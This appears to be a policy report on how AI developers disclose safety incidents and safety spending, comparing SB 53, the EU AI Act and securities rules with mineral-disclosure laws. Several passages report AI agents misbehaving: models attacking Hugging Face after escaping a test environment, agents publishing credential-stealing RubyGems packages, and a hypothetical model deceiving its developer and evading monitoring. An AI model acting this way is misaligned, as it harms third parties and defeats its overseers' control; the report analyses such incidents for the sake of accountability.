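Developers' public disclosures about these incidents have been useful but incomplete. OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack without any legal duty to do so, and in September it published six reports of other worrying behavior by its models, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. But OpenAI had not disclosed all 80 cases in California's lawsuit. The state learned of them from the company's answers to the attorney general. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but they agreed to look at only 18 days of activity and not to judge the company's safeguards. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, weeks before that period began.

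Confidentiality did not produce full reporting in Europe, although it is supposed to make companies more candid. The AI Office does not publish incident reports, and a company admits no fault by filing one. Even so, OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Confidentiality gives a company less reason to hide an event it knows it must report, but it has little effect when the company can argue that it has no duty to report.

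Public disclosure of the Hugging Face attack brought in expertise that the state lacks. Arnold and Llerena describe how academics, critics and employees of rival developers examined it in public and identified what OpenAI had left unexplained, such as how hard the test environment had been to escape. SB 53 does not let officials pass an incident report to other developers, who may have the same weakness. The public will get only the annual summary, and the first summary may contain very little if the best-known incidents of 2026 did not qualify for reporting.

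American pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalize unintentional violations that they report promptly. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports so other pilots can learn from them. LawAI suggests a weaker form of protection for AI companies, in which the European Commission would treat those that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. But there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often identify a developer even with its name removed. Leniency would also be worse for the public when the reporter is a large company that may have harmed other people.

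The SEC's rule requires registered companies to publicly disclose a material cyberattack and its effects, but lets them withhold technical details that would hamper their response. A similar rule for AI could require developers to name themselves and describe the kind of failure publicly within weeks, while officials and other developers received the technical details in confidence. Some companies would probably interpret the definition of a reportable incident narrowly to avoid publicity, so the rule would work better with LawAI's list of observable events than with SB 53's test of increased catastrophic risk.

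## Safety spending and the precedent of extraction payments

No law in force specifically requires a company to report how much it spends on AI safety. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe their safety practices but not their budgets, and the New York and Illinois laws follow its design. The EU AI Act makes developers record how much computing power they used to train a model, but not how much of that went to safety work. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must give the people responsible for safety adequate money, staff and computing power, but need not publish the amounts.

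In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged major technology companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics. Outsiders cannot tell how close any of these companies is to that share.

### What accounting rules require

US accounting standards and the international standards that listed groups in the EU use both require a company to disclose its total research and development expense for the year. Neither requires a breakdown by purpose, so the salary of a researcher who studies deception in models goes into the same figure as that of one who makes the models faster.

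From 2027, a new US standard will require public companies to break down their main expense lines in a note to the accounts, but only into employee pay, depreciation and a few other types of cost. A company whose financial year matches the calendar year will first do this in the Form 10-K it files in early 2028. Rented cloud computing has no category of its own, so a developer could include billions of dollars of it in a remainder that it only has to describe in words.

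The part of Regulation S-K that comes closest to requiring disclosure of AI safety spending is the provision in Item 101 on the cost of complying with regulation. It specifically covers spending on pollution-control facilities but has no equivalent for AI. SB 53 may have slightly expanded what the provision covers. Large developers must now follow their own safety frameworks, so testing they once did voluntarily is arguably a compliance cost. But even if that cost were material, a developer could discuss it together with the cost of complying with every other regulation.

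US rules on business segments might occasionally require a company to disclose its safety spending. A public company must disclose significant expenses that it regularly reports to the executive who allocates its resources, usually the chief executive. If that executive regularly received a figure for safety costs, and the costs were significant, the company might have to publish it. A company could avoid this by not preparing the figure, which would be bad for safety.

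The EU's sustainability standards go further for the few companies they cover. Under the 2023 version, a company must disclose how much it has allocated to its plan for dealing with a material harm if the plan needs significant spending. A developer that considered harm to its users material might therefore have to publish an amount, though it would decide for itself what the plan included.

### The figures that exist

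The most informative figure so far comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that safety work had taken about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the dates as July 13 to 20 and lists alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) among the work counted as safety.

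Wang and Soni of Reuters found no figure for safety spending in the draft of Anthropic's prospectus they reviewed. In the public version, the main costs are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. All three draw on the same pool of computing power, and Anthropic does not explain how it divides that pool.

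Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that would be about $360 million. This is a very rough guess, because one week may not represent six months, the $5.9 billion includes internal uses other than AI research, and the estimate leaves out salaries.

The draft prospectus calls safety work "resource-intensive" and describes a choice between spending limited funds on computing power, staff and safety, Wang and Soni report. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, although it has committed to far larger purchases of computing capacity. Computing power is scarcer than cash, since customers want more of it than Anthropic can supply. A chip used for safety experiments could therefore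 have been earning revenue, so the 6% is a better sign of the company's priorities than a sum of money would be.

OpenAI's best-known figure on safety spending comes from its July 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its computing power would have fallen well below 20% as the company bought more chips, because the promise covered only what it had secured by mid-2023.

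News reports can also misstate what a percentage refers to. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that Anthropic devoted 6 to 12% of its computing resources to "safety monitoring". The 6% was a share of research computing only and covered much more than monitoring. If research took up two thirds of a company's computing power, 6% of research computing would be 4% of the total.

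### What counts as safety

The share of spending that goes to safety can depend even more on the definition of safety work than on the choice of total. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on building and running its models, including $600 million on alignment and interpretability research, $500 million on filters that detect misuse, $400 million on protecting its models from theft and $300 million on testing them for dangerous capabilities. Its safety share is 6% if only the research counts and 18% if all four categories do.

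| What the company counts as safety | Amount | Share of the $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | $600 million | 6% |
| The same, plus misuse filters | $1.1 billion | 11% |
| The same, plus security and testing | $1.8 billion | 18% |

All three answers are defensible. Misuse filters stop some people from getting help with weapons, but they are also part of the cost of selling a model that customers and governments will accept. Security protects a model from criminals who could use it to do harm, and also from competitors who could profit from it. A company that reported 18% could therefore look three times as committed to safety as one that reported 6%, even if their budgets were identical.

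*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) avoids some of this confusion by keeping the categories separate. It proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, so that outsiders can check whether a company has slowed its work on more capable models. In its made-up example, 64% goes to research that makes models more capable, 4% to other research, 4% to misuse filters and 21% to serving customers, while 7% is idle. A reader who counts misuse filters as a safety measure can add them to other research and get 8%. To find other research as a share of all research, a reader can divide 4 by 68 and get almost 6%.

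Computing power is a poor measure of some safety work. Safety research usually needs less of it than training large models, as Infobae notes, so a company could employ many good safety researchers and still report that only a small share of its computing power goes to safety. Counting staff would capture those researchers, but headcount is becoming less informative as AI does more of the work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, but Soni reports that it was already running some 30,000 AI research and engineering agents at once in August. A spending figure would cover both staff and computing, but the company must decide how much of its shared computing bill to count as safety spending.

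None of these measures shows whether the work succeeded. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors the returns on its safety investments were unclear. A company that finds a cheaper way to test its models might report lower spending and be safer as a result. The share would also fall if a company doubled its spending on more capable models and left its safety budget unchanged, and outsiders might well want to know about that.

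### How a company could inflate its share

The easiest way to report more safety work is to relabel other work. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but also makes it a better product. Anthropic calls its 6% figure conservative because it classified work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Dean and Larsen would classify any work that improves capability as capability work. Under that stricter test, Anthropic's safety share would have been the same or lower.

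Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, write that a definition must still work when companies adjust or redescribe their activities to escape it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if experts can't agree on how to apply it. Dropping the exemption would suit a law meant to slow AI development, but it would leave companies with nothing to report under a law on safety spending.

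A company could also choose a favorable week to report. Safety testing probably rises shortly before a release, and a large training run can dominate the total for months. Reports covering a whole year would prevent this. Dean and Larsen suggest reports every two weeks, which would also work if no period went unreported. They also suggest that each company describe around 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked, so that readers could judge whether the company had labeled its projects honestly.

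They propose that an outside auditor check the figures against records of what each chip was doing. They believe extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error is tolerable for a limit on capability research, which uses most of the computing power in their example, but it would be larger than the entire amount used for safety research.

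Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators from several organizations work inside it and monitor figures like these. That would be an improvement on unchecked figures, but no law requires the arrangement, so Anthropic could end it. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures first in their SB 53 frameworks and later in financial disclosures, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

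### What extraction companies must report

Oil, gas and mining companies already have to report the money they pay to governments. Some countries earn billions of dollars from their natural resources while most of their people stay poor, partly because officials can steal or waste revenue that the public doesn't know about. If companies publish what they pay, citizens can ask where the money went. Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act was meant to make this possible.

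Congress listed the main kinds of payment in the act, including taxes, royalties, license fees, bonuses and production entitlements (the government's share of the oil or minerals). Payments to companies owned by a foreign government also count. The SEC set the minimum at $100,000 a year for a single payment or a series of related ones, so a company can't avoid reporting $120,000 by paying $10,000 a month.

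The word "project" caused more trouble. Congress required companies to report payments for each project but didn't define the term, and neither did the SEC in its first rule, in 2012. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, sued, and in July 2013 a federal court threw out the rule for reasons unrelated to the missing definition. The court held that the SEC had wrongly believed the law required it to publish each company's full report, and that it had not properly justified refusing to exempt payments in countries that forbid such disclosure.

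The SEC took three more years to write a second rule, and did so only after the charity Oxfam America sued over the delay. This time it defined a project as the activities under a single contract, license or lease, much as the EU had done. Congress canceled the rule in February 2017, before any company had to comply with it. Section 1504 remained law, so the SEC still had to write a rule, but it could not reissue substantially the same one.

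Under the third rule, from December 2020, a project is all of a company's extraction of one type of resource, by one method, in one province or similar area. A company with ten licenses for onshore oil wells in the same province can report a single total, so people who live near one of the wells can't find out how much the government received from that license. The rule also exempts small companies and, under certain conditions, payments that foreign law forbids a company to disclose. The first reports were due in 2024, 14 years after Congress passed the act.

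The EU adopted its own disclosure rules for extraction payments in 2013, and companies in most member states began reporting within about three years. The rules cover large private companies as well as listed ones, include logging in primary forests, and apply to payments of €100,000 or more. Companies generally report payments by contract or license, and there is no general exemption for countries that forbid disclosure.

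In *How Dodd–Frank Mandated Disclosures Harm, Rather than Protect, Investors*, Burton (2016) objected that the disclosures required by section 1504 have nothing to do with a company's value and would make the facts that matter harder to find. He cited the SEC's estimate that the 2012 rule would cost companies between $173 million and $385 million a year. He also argued that once disclosure no longer has to help investors value a company, there is almost no limit to what lawmakers can demand. This objection is weaker for safety spending at a frontier developer. Anthropic has told investors that it expects the market to reward safe systems and that a serious incident could badly damage its business, so investors have a financial reason to ask what it spends on prevention.

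The European rules let researchers test whether such reports change what companies do. Thomas Rauter's *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment Policies Abroad* (2020) compared companies that had to disclose with competitors that did not. The disclosing companies increased their payments to foreign governments but invested less abroad and obtained fewer extraction licenses than their competitors. Host countries may have received a better deal from the companies that reported, while some of the business may have gone to companies that did not.

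### What carries over to safety spending

The extraction rules show that a law can define a kind of spending precisely enough for companies to report it. A law on safety spending could likewise list categories, such as alignment research, misuse filters, security and testing, and require a separate amount for each. Readers could then calculate the 6%, 11% or 18% for themselves. The dispute over projects also shows why detail matters. Readers could not tell from a single company-wide total whether the company had tested its newest model or spent the money on filters for an old one.

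Payments to governments are much easier to check than safety spending because the recipient, such as a finance ministry collecting mining royalties, also knows what was paid. In countries that have joined the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, an international program, governments publish what they receive, and independent administrators have often compared those figures with what companies say they paid. Most safety spending stays inside the developer, as salaries and the use of its own or rented chips. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing power it sold, but usually not what the customer used it for. Outside evaluators and university researchers could confirm the money they received, but that is probably a small part of the total.

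The missing recipient would also make it hard to repeat Rauter's study for AI. When a mining company pays more in royalties, a government has more money. If AI developers reported higher safety spending after a disclosure law, researchers would need access to the companies' internal records to find out whether they had done more safety work or only relabeled existing spending.

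## Parent companies, subsidiaries and private companies

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models, does not report to US investors separately because it belongs to Alphabet. A registrant files one set of reports for itself and every company it controls, as if they were a single business. This stops a parent from hiding losses in a subsidiary, but it also means that Alphabet judges whether an event at the laboratory is material relative to the whole group's business.

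Alphabet's revenue was $128 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), so a safety failure costing $1 billion would have equaled 0.8% of it. The same failure would have equaled about 6% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter, which was about $17 billion according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Anthropic would therefore be much more likely to have to tell investors about the failure, even if the harm to outsiders was identical.

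### Laboratories inside larger groups

Accounting rules require a public company to report results for each of its main lines of business, called segments, so a laboratory with its own segment stays partly visible. Alphabet has three segments, but it reports the development of its frontier models outside them. Its annual report for 2025 says that it has centralized this work and reports it under "Alphabet-level activities". Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* describes this as a category for shared costs. Investors can look up YouTube's advertising revenue every quarter, but they see the cost of developing Gemini only in combination with other costs.

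British law gives outsiders a little more information because it requires subsidiaries to file their own accounts. Google DeepMind's London company files them, but they cover only part of the laboratory and can appear nine months after the financial year ends.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is easier to see inside its parent. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, listed its own shares in June and made AI one of its three segments. From April to June, the segment brought in $2.56 billion of SpaceX's $7.8 billion revenue and accounted for $15.8 billion of its $18.4 billion capital spending, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Projects $1T in SpaceX Revenue After Spending $16B on A.I* (2026). SpaceX would struggle to argue that a serious failure in a third of its business was immaterial.

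Segment figures contain no information about safety, however. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter has a numbered item for mine safety, as the form requires, but none for AI safety. The items on mine safety, lawsuits and risk factors are all on one page, along with three others.

News about a laboratory can also go undisclosed once a larger company owns it. Most of xAI's co-founders left in the two months after its sale to SpaceX. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC that SpaceX had omitted the departures from its prospectus, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The group wanted to know whether xAI was still worth what SpaceX had recorded, but the departures also matter to anyone judging xAI's safety. Form 8-K would not normally have required SpaceX to report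 them, because its item on departures covers the registrant's own directors and top officers, not those of a subsidiary.

Filings that describe a whole group as "we" can also make it unclear which company faces a risk. SpaceX told investors about allegations that people had used its AI products to make sexual images without consent, including images of children, and warned that it could lose access to some markets because of the resulting inquiries. According to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), it was not clear whether regulators could bar all of SpaceX from those markets or only xAI. The distinction matters because the group earns most of its revenue from satellite internet.

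Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that size helps to explain why Amazon and Apple so rarely warned of the risks behind their incidents. Apple had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 12 of its 72 incidents (17%), and Amazon before only 5% of its incidents. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the eight companies with the most disclosed incidents include very large ones such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and those eight had disclosed the risk type in advance for 54% of their incidents. The other 137 companies, including Amazon and Apple, had done so for 17%. Removing those two would raise the figure only to about a quarter.

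Disclosure also seems to depend on a company's role. Companies had disclosed the risk in advance for 58% of incidents in which they had provided the AI system, but for 24% of those in which they had used someone else's. Tesla, whose driver-assistance features are a large part of what it sells, reached 93%. Filings are therefore less likely to cover a laboratory whose models are a sideline for its parent than one whose models are the parent's main product.

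A company's consolidated reports cover only the businesses it controls. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI but doesn't control it, so it reports the value of the stake without treating OpenAI's business as its own. Alphabet likewise owns part of SpaceX without controlling it. When SpaceX's share price fell in the third quarter, Alphabet reported a loss on its investment, but nobody could learn anything about xAI's models from that loss.

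### Rules that count the whole group

California's SB 53 places heavier duties on large developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, "collectively had annual gross revenues in excess of $500 million" in the previous calendar year (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. Google DeepMind would therefore count as a large developer even if it had no revenue of its own. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, an independent start-up that went from no revenue to $2 billion in 2026 would not become a large developer until January 2027.

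The mine safety rule in the Dodd-Frank Act requires a registrant to name each mine for which it has something to report, even if a subsidiary runs the mine. A similar rule for AI would require Alphabet to list each frontier model and its incidents, even if they were small compared with the group's advertising business.

A developer could try to escape a size threshold by dividing itself into several companies that each fall below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider this objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which proposes applying AI safety rules to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They reply that courts and regulators have dealt with such tricks before. Labor law can treat closely linked companies as one employer, and banking law has tests for who really controls a company. They add that so few companies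 work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. SB 53's affiliate rule deals with the same problem for revenue, but it doesn't settle which company in a group must do the reporting.

### A worked example

Suppose a listed parent with $100 billion in annual revenue owns two companies. The training company builds a model using 2 × 10²⁶ computing operations and has no outside customers. The sales company offers the model under its own brand in California and the EU. Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026) reports that OpenAI has set up a subsidiary, nicknamed DeployCo, to build AI into other companies' operations. This moves OpenAI closer to such a structure, though it also sells its models itself.

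| Law | Parent | Training company | Sales company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Files for all three, and reports what is material to the group | No filings of its own | No filings of its own |
| California SB 53 | Probably nothing, unless it began the training itself | Safety framework, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use; a transparency report if it releases the model | Nothing, unless its own retraining produces a frontier model |
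| EU AI Act | Nothing directly | Duties of a provider if it puts the model on the market | Probably the duties of a provider, because it sells the model under its own name |

The affiliate rule works as intended here, since the training company counts as large despite having no revenue. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold, so the sales company could also become a frontier developer by modifying a model. If the original model had fallen just short of the threshold and the sales company's fine-tuning took the total past it, the sales company would arguably have crossed it.

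Splitting training and sales between sister companies creates some gaps, however. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a frontier developer makes a new model available to a third party. The training company could argue that it has released nothing because its sister company is not a third party. The sales company has released the model but did not train it. California's attorney general would have a good argument that the training company releases the model through its sister, but no court has ruled on the question.

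Incident reports are a harder problem when one company trains the model and an affiliate sells it. SB 53 counts a model's deception as a critical safety incident only if the model deceives its developer. If the sales company runs the monitoring and the model evades it, the training company could argue that the model did not deceive its developer. Even for an incident that clearly qualifies, the 15 days for reporting it begin only when the developer discovers it, and the sales company's staff might have known for weeks. California could close both gaps by treating an affiliate's knowledge and controls as the developer's own.

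### Why large companies can stay private

A company can become a registrant without selling shares to the public if it has enough shareholders. Until 2012, a company with more than $10 million in assets had to start reporting once its share register listed 500 holders. According to Strauss and colleagues, this rule forced Google and Facebook to go public as they grew. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit to 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are people with high incomes or substantial wealth, and certain institutions. The Act also excluded employees who receive shares as pay from the count.

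A special purpose vehicle, a fund set up to invest in one company, counts as a single holder no matter how many people invest in it. Under an older SEC rule, the company must instead count the people behind the vehicle if it knows, or should know, that the vehicle's main purpose is to avoid registration. That is hard to prove when the vehicle also pools money.

Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees who received shares as pay, 300 wealthy investors who own shares directly, and 40 special purpose vehicles with 100 investors each. About 7,300 people have money at stake. The company would have had 3,340 holders under the old rule, enough to require it to report, but it has only 340 under the present rule, which excludes the employees. Restoring the limit of 500 would make no difference to this company unless Congress also required employees to be counted again. For a developer that pays its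 staff in shares, the exclusion of employees can therefore matter more than the higher limit.

About three quarters of the AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected involved no registrant. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registrant except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X came next among the private companies. Reversing the JOBS Act would require only some of the organizations involved to register, because others may be police forces, small businesses or foreign companies.

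### Which developers now report to investors

Public-company reporting rules now cover two of those private companies. They cover X through SpaceX, which owns X's parent, xAI, and they cover Anthropic because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic must now file regular reports with the SEC. If its financial year ends in December, its first Form 10-K will be due by the end of March 2027, although the SEC has proposed easing some duties for newly listed companies. While it was private, Anthropic could have stopped volunteering information. It must now keep its risk factors up to date, but going public did not give it a specific duty to report AI safety incidents to investors.

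OpenAI is still private. It submitted a confidential draft prospectus on June 8 and said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to *OpenAI files for IPO, the latest in a stream of possible AI* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). SEC staff therefore already had the draft when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, but investors could not read it.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). *Die größten Börsengänge 2027* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI is aiming for the first half of that year, though the company has not announced a date.

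Foreign companies listed in the United States usually report less often than American ones. Most file an annual report on Form 20-F, or Form 40-F for some Canadian companies, and no quarterly report on Form 10-Q. They use Form 6-K instead of Form 8-K, mainly to pass on information they have published or had to publish elsewhere. These filings can still be informative. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Nio, a Chinese carmaker, added detail to its risk warning in April 2026 after a recall involving AI software.

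Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and do not report to the SEC. Hong Kong law requires listed companies to disclose information likely to materially affect their share price, which is again a financial test. The stock exchange also requires an annual report on environmental and social matters, with a heading for product responsibility but none for AI. The EU AI Act depends less on where a company lists, because it covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including an unlisted Chinese one.

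### Whether to extend reporting to large private companies

Strauss and colleagues want Congress to reverse the 2012 changes, arguing that private AI developers now affect people who never chose to invest in them. When OpenAI announced deals with Shopify, Etsy and the chipmaker AMD, those companies' shares rose sharply, but their shareholders could not read OpenAI's accounts to judge what the deals were worth. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also raised more than $50 billion in venture capital in 2025, so a developer can grow very large before it needs public investors.

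The usual reply is that public reporting makes it harder for young companies to raise money, requires them to pay for audits and lawyers, and lets competitors read what they file. Congress wanted to spare young companies this in 2012, and the SEC under Atkins is trying to attract companies to the stock market by making it easier to list and stay listed. Cost is a good reason to exempt a small company with hundreds of shareholders, but not OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in one funding round in March 2026. A threshold based on size, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for AI safety rules, would separate the two cases better than a count of shareholders.

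A stronger objection is that securities law is meant to inform investors. Wealthy investors can demand information before they invest, so they need public filings less. If the aim is to protect the public from dangerous models, requiring a developer to register is an indirect way to do it, because its reports would still cover only what matters to investors.

Going public may also change a developer's priorities. Early in December, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that becoming a public company would bring more scrutiny of its business figures, and that most projects should aim for results within about six months, NTV reports. Safety research that takes years to pay off could get lower priority under such a rule. A company can be a registrant without listing its shares and so avoid some of this pressure, but a company that has to publish its accounts anyway has less reason to stay off the stock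 market. SB 53 avoids the problem by applying to both private and listed developers, though it does not require them to publish accounts.

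## Suppliers: what conflict minerals reports show

A company's suppliers usually fall outside its reporting boundary, which defines whose activities its reports must cover. The company that reports on an AI system may therefore not be the one that knows the system's dangers.

Suppose a hospital buys software that turns doctors' recordings into patient notes. The small company that sells the software uses a general-purpose model to write the notes. Another company trained the model, and a cloud company runs it. The company that trained the model updates it, and it starts leaving some drug allergies out of the notes. The doctors may notice the gaps without knowing that the model has changed, and the company that changed it has never seen the notes.

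### Who knows what in an AI supply chain

| Link in the chain | Can usually know | Usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Where the data came from and how it was collected | What a model trained on the data can do |
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model, which failures it found and when it changed the model | How well the model works inside each customer's product |
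| Cloud host | Which customers use which model, and when the service fails | The developer's unpublished test results |
| Application maker | The instructions and data it added, and the results of its own tests | Most of the training data and the developer's unpublished test results |
| User company | Whom the system affects and which errors its staff catch | Which version of the model is running and how the developer tested it |

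One company can fill several of these roles. Google trains models, rents out computing power and makes applications. The hospital, by contrast, depends on what three other companies choose to tell it.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies at the end of the chain, which only use an AI system, are less than half as likely as providers to have disclosed to investors the risk behind an incident. Companies that both provide and use the system fall in between. The researchers suggest that user companies may rely on general warnings about defective products. Such warnings can miss risks specific to AI, such as a provider changing a system without telling its customers.

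A user company may leave a danger out of its filings because it does not know about it, or because it knows and considers the danger immaterial. In the second case, more information from its supplier would not change the filings.

### The steps of section 1502

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and its neighbors, is the best-documented law requiring companies to report on their suppliers. The SEC adopted its rule in 2012, and companies first reported in 2014. A registrant goes through up to four steps:

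1. It decides whether it makes products, or pays others to make them, for which any of the four minerals is necessary. If not, it has nothing to report.
2. It makes a reasonable inquiry, in good faith, into which country the minerals came from. The rule does not prescribe a method.
3. If it has reason to believe that they may have come from the DRC or its neighbors, and not from scrap, it must investigate their source and the route they took (due diligence), following a recognized framework.
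4. It describes its inquiry on Form SD, an annual form for special disclosures. If the investigation has not ruled out the DRC and its neighbors, it attaches a longer conflict minerals report.

A company that designs phones and hires a factory to make them must go through these steps because phones contain tantalum, but a bank that buys the phones for its staff does not have to. An AI law with the same boundary would cover the software company in the hospital example but not the hospital.

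Under the law, a company that finds it has bought minerals from an armed group only has to report the purchase and faces no sanction for it, as Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. Congress hoped that publicity would make companies change suppliers, which would cut the armed groups' income.

### Why companies trace minerals through smelters

According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), commenters on the SEC's rule estimated that about 280,000 suppliers could be selling to some 6,000 companies registered with the SEC. Minerals may change hands many times between the mine and a phone maker, which has no contract with most of the companies in between.

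But nearly all the ore passes through a limited number of smelters and refineries. The US Geological Survey (USGS 2014) describes these plants as the link through which companies can trace the minerals to a mine. Ore arrives in bags that may carry a tag from the mine, and the rock around tin, tantalum and tungsten gives further clues to the ore's origin. After the smelter mixes ore from many places, the origin of the finished metal is much harder to determine. Manufacturers therefore try to trace their metal back to a smelter and rely on the smelter to know where its ore came from.

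GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) estimates that 95% of the companies that filed in 2023 had surveyed their suppliers, and 93% of those used the same standard questionnaire. About 79% used results from programs that audit smelters and list the ones that pass. One audit can serve hundreds of manufacturers, which is much cheaper than having each of them investigate the same smelter.

The system depends on the accuracy of the smelters' information. Smelters rely mostly on documents, and smugglers have used genuine tags to pass off ore from other mines. Smelters also regard their sources as trade secrets, so some audit programs publish only one combined list of source countries for all their smelters. A manufacturer can't use that list to find out where its own metal came from. Some smelters have left the programs, arguing that many of their direct customers don't have to file with the SEC.

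### How many companies can say where their minerals came from

GAO found that in the first year of reporting, 67% of companies could not determine whether their minerals came from the DRC or its neighbors. Among companies that had carried out due diligence, the share was also 67% in 2015, according to GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016), and 44% in 2020, according to its *Conflict Minerals* (2021). GAO estimated the share at 53% for 2022 and 62% for 2023. The recent estimates come from samples and could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. Even so, this measure showed no lasting improvement over ten years of reporting. The 2023 figure is the latest because the law required no further GAO reports after 2024.

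In 2023, 63% of companies reached a preliminary answer about the origin of their minerals after a first inquiry, up from 49% in 2015. But investigating further often left them less certain. About a third could not say where their minerals came from after the first inquiry, compared with 62% after due diligence. This is because a company needs only a reason for suspicion to give a preliminary answer, whereas determining origin through due diligence requires evidence about particular shipments.

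Companies also explain in their filings why the evidence is hard to get. About 43% reported incomplete or inaccurate survey answers, and 66% mentioned complex supply chains or a lack of information about particular products. Some suppliers answer for everything they sell, so a company that buys one component receives a list of smelters that may have nothing to do with that component.

Companies know even less about whether their purchases helped armed groups. None could say in 2014, and about 3% of those that had carried out due diligence could in 2015. By 2023 the share had reached 15%, and all of those companies reported that their minerals had not benefited armed groups.

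The International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited 829 mines in the eastern DRC between 2021 and 2023. It found that armed groups, army units or armed criminal networks interfered at 35% of the small tin, tantalum and tungsten sites and at 55% of the small gold sites. The companies' statements may still be true, since companies that buy from well-monitored mines are the most likely to be able to trace their minerals. But their reports do not show who buys from the other mines.

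### Effects on sourcing and on people near the mines

Industry representatives told GAO that the rule had made companies learn about their supply chains and press smelters to accept audits. One company dropped every smelter that did not meet an audit program's standards. In 2023, 42 companies also reported on cobalt, which the rule does not cover. This is reasonable evidence that some companies changed how they buy, but much of it comes from interviews with 13 people in the industry, whose views GAO does not treat as representative.

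The evidence on violence is less favorable to the law. GAO compared the territories in the eastern DRC that the law was likely to affect most with less affected ones from 2004 to 2022, controlling for fixed differences between territories, events that affected the whole region, and changes in mineral prices and rainfall. It found that violence did not fall, and that in the average affected territory with gold mines, the law was associated with a 43% to 95% increase in the chance of a violent event in a given month, relative to the years before it passed. A separate analysis found that the law probably had no effect on violence in neighboring countries.

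GAO also reviewed academic studies by Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim, Nik Stoop and colleagues, Jeffrey Bloem, and Bok Baik and colleagues. Most had broadly similar findings.

| Study | What it examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim (2017) | Short-term effects, before 2013 | Armed groups looted and attacked civilians more often |
| Stoop and colleagues (2018) | Territories with an average number of gold mines | Battles rose by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28% |
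| Bloem (2023) | Conflict up to 2016, and jobs at mines from 2009 to 2017 | The probability of conflict roughly doubled; tin, tantalum and tungsten mines had 42–51% fewer workers |
| Baik and colleagues (2024) | The period after companies began filing in 2014 | Conflict became less likely around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely around gold mines |

Gold explains much of this pattern. It is valuable, easy to carry and easy to melt, and most Congolese gold goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia that the SEC's rule does not cover. As the other three minerals became harder to sell, armed groups apparently moved to the gold mines and fought over them. Miners who had lost their jobs also had more reason to join an armed group.

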